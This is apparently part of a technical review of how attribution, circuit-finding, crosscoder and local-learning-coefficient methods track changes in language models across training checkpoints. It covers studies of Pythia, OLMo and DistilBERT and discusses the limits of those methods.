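In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut in the training data. The first token indicated the correct label in 80 per cent of the training texts, while the validation texts had no such token. On 200 training texts with the shortcut, the planted token's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3. DistilBERT's best validation accuracy on film reviews was 89.9 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent without the shortcut. A developer with no clean run for comparison might not notice the difference. On the question task,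 the drop was larger, from 88.9 to 84.6 per cent.

This is a more convincing use of repeated attribution, but the evidence comes from the planted token's share rather than from drift. A model that adopted the shortcut in the first epoch and kept using it would have low drift throughout. Measuring the share also requires knowing which token to watch.

### Circuits at successive checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used IG to look for circuits throughout training. They ran EAP-IG, which scores the connections between a model's components, on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of 154 checkpoints, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. The four tasks included verb agreement and IOI, in which the model must name the person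 who receives something.

In IOI, the heads that copy the correct name appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the models learned the task. The heads then changed while performance held steady. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model's method had changed along with its heads. The fully trained Pythia-160m detects the repeated name, uses that to direct attention, and then copies the right name or suppresses the wrong one. By intervening on the heads involved, they found that each step remained important at later checkpoints and in larger models. They conclude that studying one checkpoint can be informative about earlier and later ones.

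This is good evidence that a final circuit can resemble its predecessors. However, Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps from the finished model, and began testing for them only once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. Their test could not detect any different method the model may have used before then. Circuits from earlier checkpoints would not have shown whether it used one, because the model had almost no ability at that stage, and a circuit that keeps 80 per cent of that ability explains very little. Tigges and colleagues call such circuits generally not meaningful.

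Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, instead applied information flow routes to 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and to the finished model, using factual sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They chose this method partly because it takes less computation than EAP-IG or patching. They could not use it on Pythia, whose layers compute attention and the feed-forward step in parallel.

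The number of heads that played a part in these sentences rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. From one checkpoint to the next, 95 per cent of the heads that contributed to whole sentences kept that role, compared with only 48 per cent of the heads that contributed to the answers for particular facts.

Hakimi and colleagues emphasise that the fact-specific heads in the finished model had an overlap of just 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint. But that checkpoint was saved after 838 billion tokens and the finished model was trained on 2,731 billion, so more than two thirds of training lay between them. The overlap shows that heads changed roles at some point in this period, but not that they were still changing near the end.

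Feed-forward blocks seemed more stable than heads. The paper acknowledges that this may be an effect of the method, which used a much higher threshold for the blocks and treated all the neurons in a block as one unit. Individual neurons could change roles while the whole block kept contributing to everything.

### Following features with crosscoders

An attention head stays in the same position in the network, so a researcher can easily find it again at the next checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues had to match sparse autoencoder features by correlation because those features have no fixed position. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Read Out* that such matching is error-prone, because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

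A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations that the same text produces at every checkpoint and combines them into a single list of feature strengths, f. It then reconstructs the activation at each checkpoint c from that list:

x̂_c = W_c f + b_c

Each checkpoint has its own matrix W_c, whose columns are the directions that the features add. A feature is absent at a checkpoint if its column in that matrix is close to zero.

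Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints and used IG to date when each feature mattered for verb agreement. For each checkpoint, they estimated the effect e_c of setting the feature to zero, and then computed its share of the total:

share_c = |e_c| / Σ |e|

The researchers compared Pythia-1b after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the three checkpoints, so it mattered mainly from the second onwards. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy on agreement barely changed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but some important features were specific to one of these two checkpoints. The researchers caution that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions, and that IG does not strictly guarantee a causal effect.

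Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160m and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. For the smaller model, they used IG to score features on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or their endings. Three of these later features each had the largest effect at different checkpoints.

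Ge and colleagues checked the IG scores by ablation. Removing a few tens of top-ranked features was enough to disrupt the task, and keeping only those was enough to recover it. But they ranked features by their average score over all 32 checkpoints, 20 of which come from the first 7 per cent of training. A feature that became important only late in training would therefore rank too low for its role in the finished model.

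They also found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their old directions. Someone who matched features by direction would have concluded that new features had replaced the old ones. The crosscoder treats them as the same features because they are active on the same tokens. This is a reasonable definition, but it gives each feature only one list of activation strengths, shared by all the checkpoints. If a feature gradually came to respond to different words, the crosscoder would have to split it into several.

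### When induction heads and attention sinks form

In the three models whose induction heads changed during training, Xu also dated when heads became attention sinks. The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first checkpoint that met each condition:

| | Pythia-1b | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest public checkpoint | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
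| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks. The order is clear for the 50 per cent threshold, but the ratio is uncertain. OLMo crossed that threshold for induction heads between 10 and 23 billion tokens and for sinks between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. OLMoE already had its induction heads at the earliest public checkpoint. With the 10 per cent threshold, its ratio would be only about 2, and in Pythia-1b induction heads and sinks form at the same checkpoint.

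The apparent speed of a change also depends on the spacing between checkpoints. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, a gap about half as long as Pythia-1b's entire training. Xu calls this a sharp transition but acknowledges that it could be sharper or smoother than it appears. A gradual rise over that period would look just as sudden.

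A series of checkpoints can miss a short stage entirely. The smaller Pythia models entered their nearest-noun stage after about 0.3 to 1.1 billion tokens. If OLMo and OLMoE went through a similar stage at a similar time, it was over before their first public checkpoints.

### Sinks that lower other tokens' scores

The growth of sinks can make attention flow and rollout fall for a word that the model relies on as much as before. Suppose that the 16-layer decoder with equal attention develops the sink from the earlier example, in which every later position gives the first word 0.9 of its attention. The scores of "key" in "the key to the cabinets" change as follows:

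| Method | Before the sinks | After the sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention flow, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The first word's value vectors may be close to zero, while those of the other words grow enough to make up for their smaller weights. "Key" could then contribute about as much as before, even though both scores fall steeply.

In Pythia-1b, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 11 per cent after 6 billion tokens to 58 per cent at the end of training, so a long series of scores based on attention could drift towards the first token for most of training. Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any of the three models, so attention in those layers is less exposed to this problem. IG avoids it by measuring the output, but using the output creates other problems.

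### Changes in the baseline and the output matrix

Completeness ties the sum of the IG scores to the outputs on the real input and the baseline, and training changes both. Suppose the logit gap in favour of "is" stays at 2 for "the key to the cabinets" while the gap for the baseline changes:

| Checkpoint | Gap for the phrase | Gap for the baseline | Sum of IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 2 | 0 |
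| Middle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Late | 2 | −3 | 5 |

At the early checkpoint, the model's output favors "is" whatever the input, so the attributions sum to zero. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the sum more than doubles because the output for the baseline changes, while the output for the phrase stays the same. If the baseline is all-zero embeddings, which are never an input in training, this change may be unrelated to how the model processes real text. Training also changes the words' embeddings, so the path from zero to the phrase differs at each checkpoint.

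Reporting the output on the baseline at every checkpoint would at least show such changes. "The keys to the cabinets" is a better baseline for this example because the comparison then means the same thing at every checkpoint.

Another complication comes from the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. If h is that vector and w is the matrix's row for a word, the word's logit is h · w. Between two checkpoints, He and colleagues split the change in the logit into three parts:

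Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

For example, if h and w are single numbers that both start at 1, and h rises to 2 and w to 3, the logit rises from 1 to 6. Of this increase of 5, the change in h alone accounts for 1, the change in w alone for 2, and the interaction between the two changes for the other 2. The logits alone don't reveal this split. IG scores for a logit have the same ambiguity, because the gradients pass through the same matrix.

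At step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1b wrongly prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He et al. applied the output matrix from the end of training to the same final vector, the preference switched to "are". An attribution on the step-1,000 logits would explain the wrong answer but would not show that the vector already favoured the right one under the later matrix. The output matrix changes most between about 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training, when many studies find that abilities first appear.

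One remedy is to compute the attributions at each checkpoint twice, once with that checkpoint's own output matrix and once with a single matrix used for every checkpoint. If "key" gains importance only when each checkpoint uses its own matrix, the change probably comes from the output matrix.

### What rescaling hides

Researchers often rescale scores to make checkpoints easier to compare, but this can remove the change they are looking for. Dhayalkar's method turns both (0.03, 0.01) and (3, 1) into (0.75, 0.25), so the rescaled scores stay the same when the effect of both tokens grows a hundredfold. It also turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) into the same scores, so it measures no drift when the second token starts to count against the answer.

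Bayazit and colleagues' shares have the same limits. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 gets the same shares as one with effects of 2, 4 and 2. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the problem by looking only at features with large effects. Tigges and colleagues rescaled each type of head's total score across checkpoints, which shows when a behaviour grew but makes its strength harder to compare between models. The original scores should therefore appear alongside the rescaled ones.

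### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) also describes one checkpoint at a time, but it varies the parameters instead of the input. It measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their current values. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within t of the checkpoint's loss. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

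as t approaches zero. (This λ is unrelated to the weight on attention.) If the loss is a², the settings within t run from −√t to √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so the coefficient is 1/2. For a⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, it is 1/4.

The toy model G = abx, with loss (1 − ab)²/2, has two parameters, but its coefficient at (1, 1) is also 1/2 instead of 1. The parameters can move along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss, so only one direction counts toward the coefficient. The coefficient is the same at (2, 0.5), so, like IG's token scores, it doesn't distinguish these two endpoints or reveal their different starting points.

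In a transformer, researchers have to estimate the local learning coefficient. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) sample parameters near the checkpoint by taking noisy gradient steps, with a penalty for moving too far away. They average the increase in loss over these samples and multiply it by a constant. In their refined version, they vary only one head's parameters, or measure the loss on one kind of text.

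They applied this to a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged, but heads with the same function had curves of similar shape. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary data, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head did the most damage on patterns with punctuation and special characters.

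The coefficient can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about related work on small transformers, describes stages that are hard to see in the loss. A language model first learned pairs of words, then longer sequences, then the two parts of the induction mechanism. The researchers placed the boundaries between stages where the LLC curve stopped rising or falling, then used other tests to determine what the model had learned.

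However, the LLC can't replace attribution for the question about "key" and "cabinets". It needs no baseline input, but it gives no token scores, and a change in a head's coefficient doesn't show which word the head uses.

Its theory also fits training imperfectly, because the estimate assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The post calls tracking the coefficient through training a "slight sleight of hand", though one that other measurements support. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their values are accurate, but have reason to believe that the order of the heads is correct.

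### Causes and larger models

Even a dense series of accurate scores would only establish an order of events. If a feature for plural nouns appears before the model gets agreement right, the feature may have made this possible, or both may depend on something else. To separate such possibilities in BERT, Chen and colleagues needed to suppress syntactic attention during training. In a similar experiment on the output matrix, He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. When it learned faster, the models could sooner express what their final vectors already contained, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but a series of scores from a single run could not have tested the effect of the matrix's learning speed at all.

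Other methods look for causes in the training data. Barez and colleagues describe TracIn, which estimates how much a training example influenced a prediction. At each of several checkpoints, it computes the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example and the test example, then adds up these products. A positive product means that a small step to reduce the loss on the training example would also reduce the loss on the test example. The sum leaves out whatever happened between the checkpoints.

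*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) closes these gaps for small transformers. The researchers first train a model and find the direction that represents a feature. They then repeat the training with the same seed and data order, so that the model follows the same trajectory. During this second run, they add up the estimated influences on the feature over every batch. This requires control of the whole training run, which outsiders rarely have for a large model.

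Public checkpoints exist mainly for small models. OLMo-7B, which Hakimi and colleagues studied, and the largest Pythia model in Ge and colleagues' study each have about seven billion parameters. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* compares AttnLRP scores across checkpoints of another model of this size, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to test whether attribution can reflect how a model learns to make fewer mistakes. It finds that token attribution is informative for some failures but not all.

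Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but looked for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion because of the computation required. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, would show different trends.
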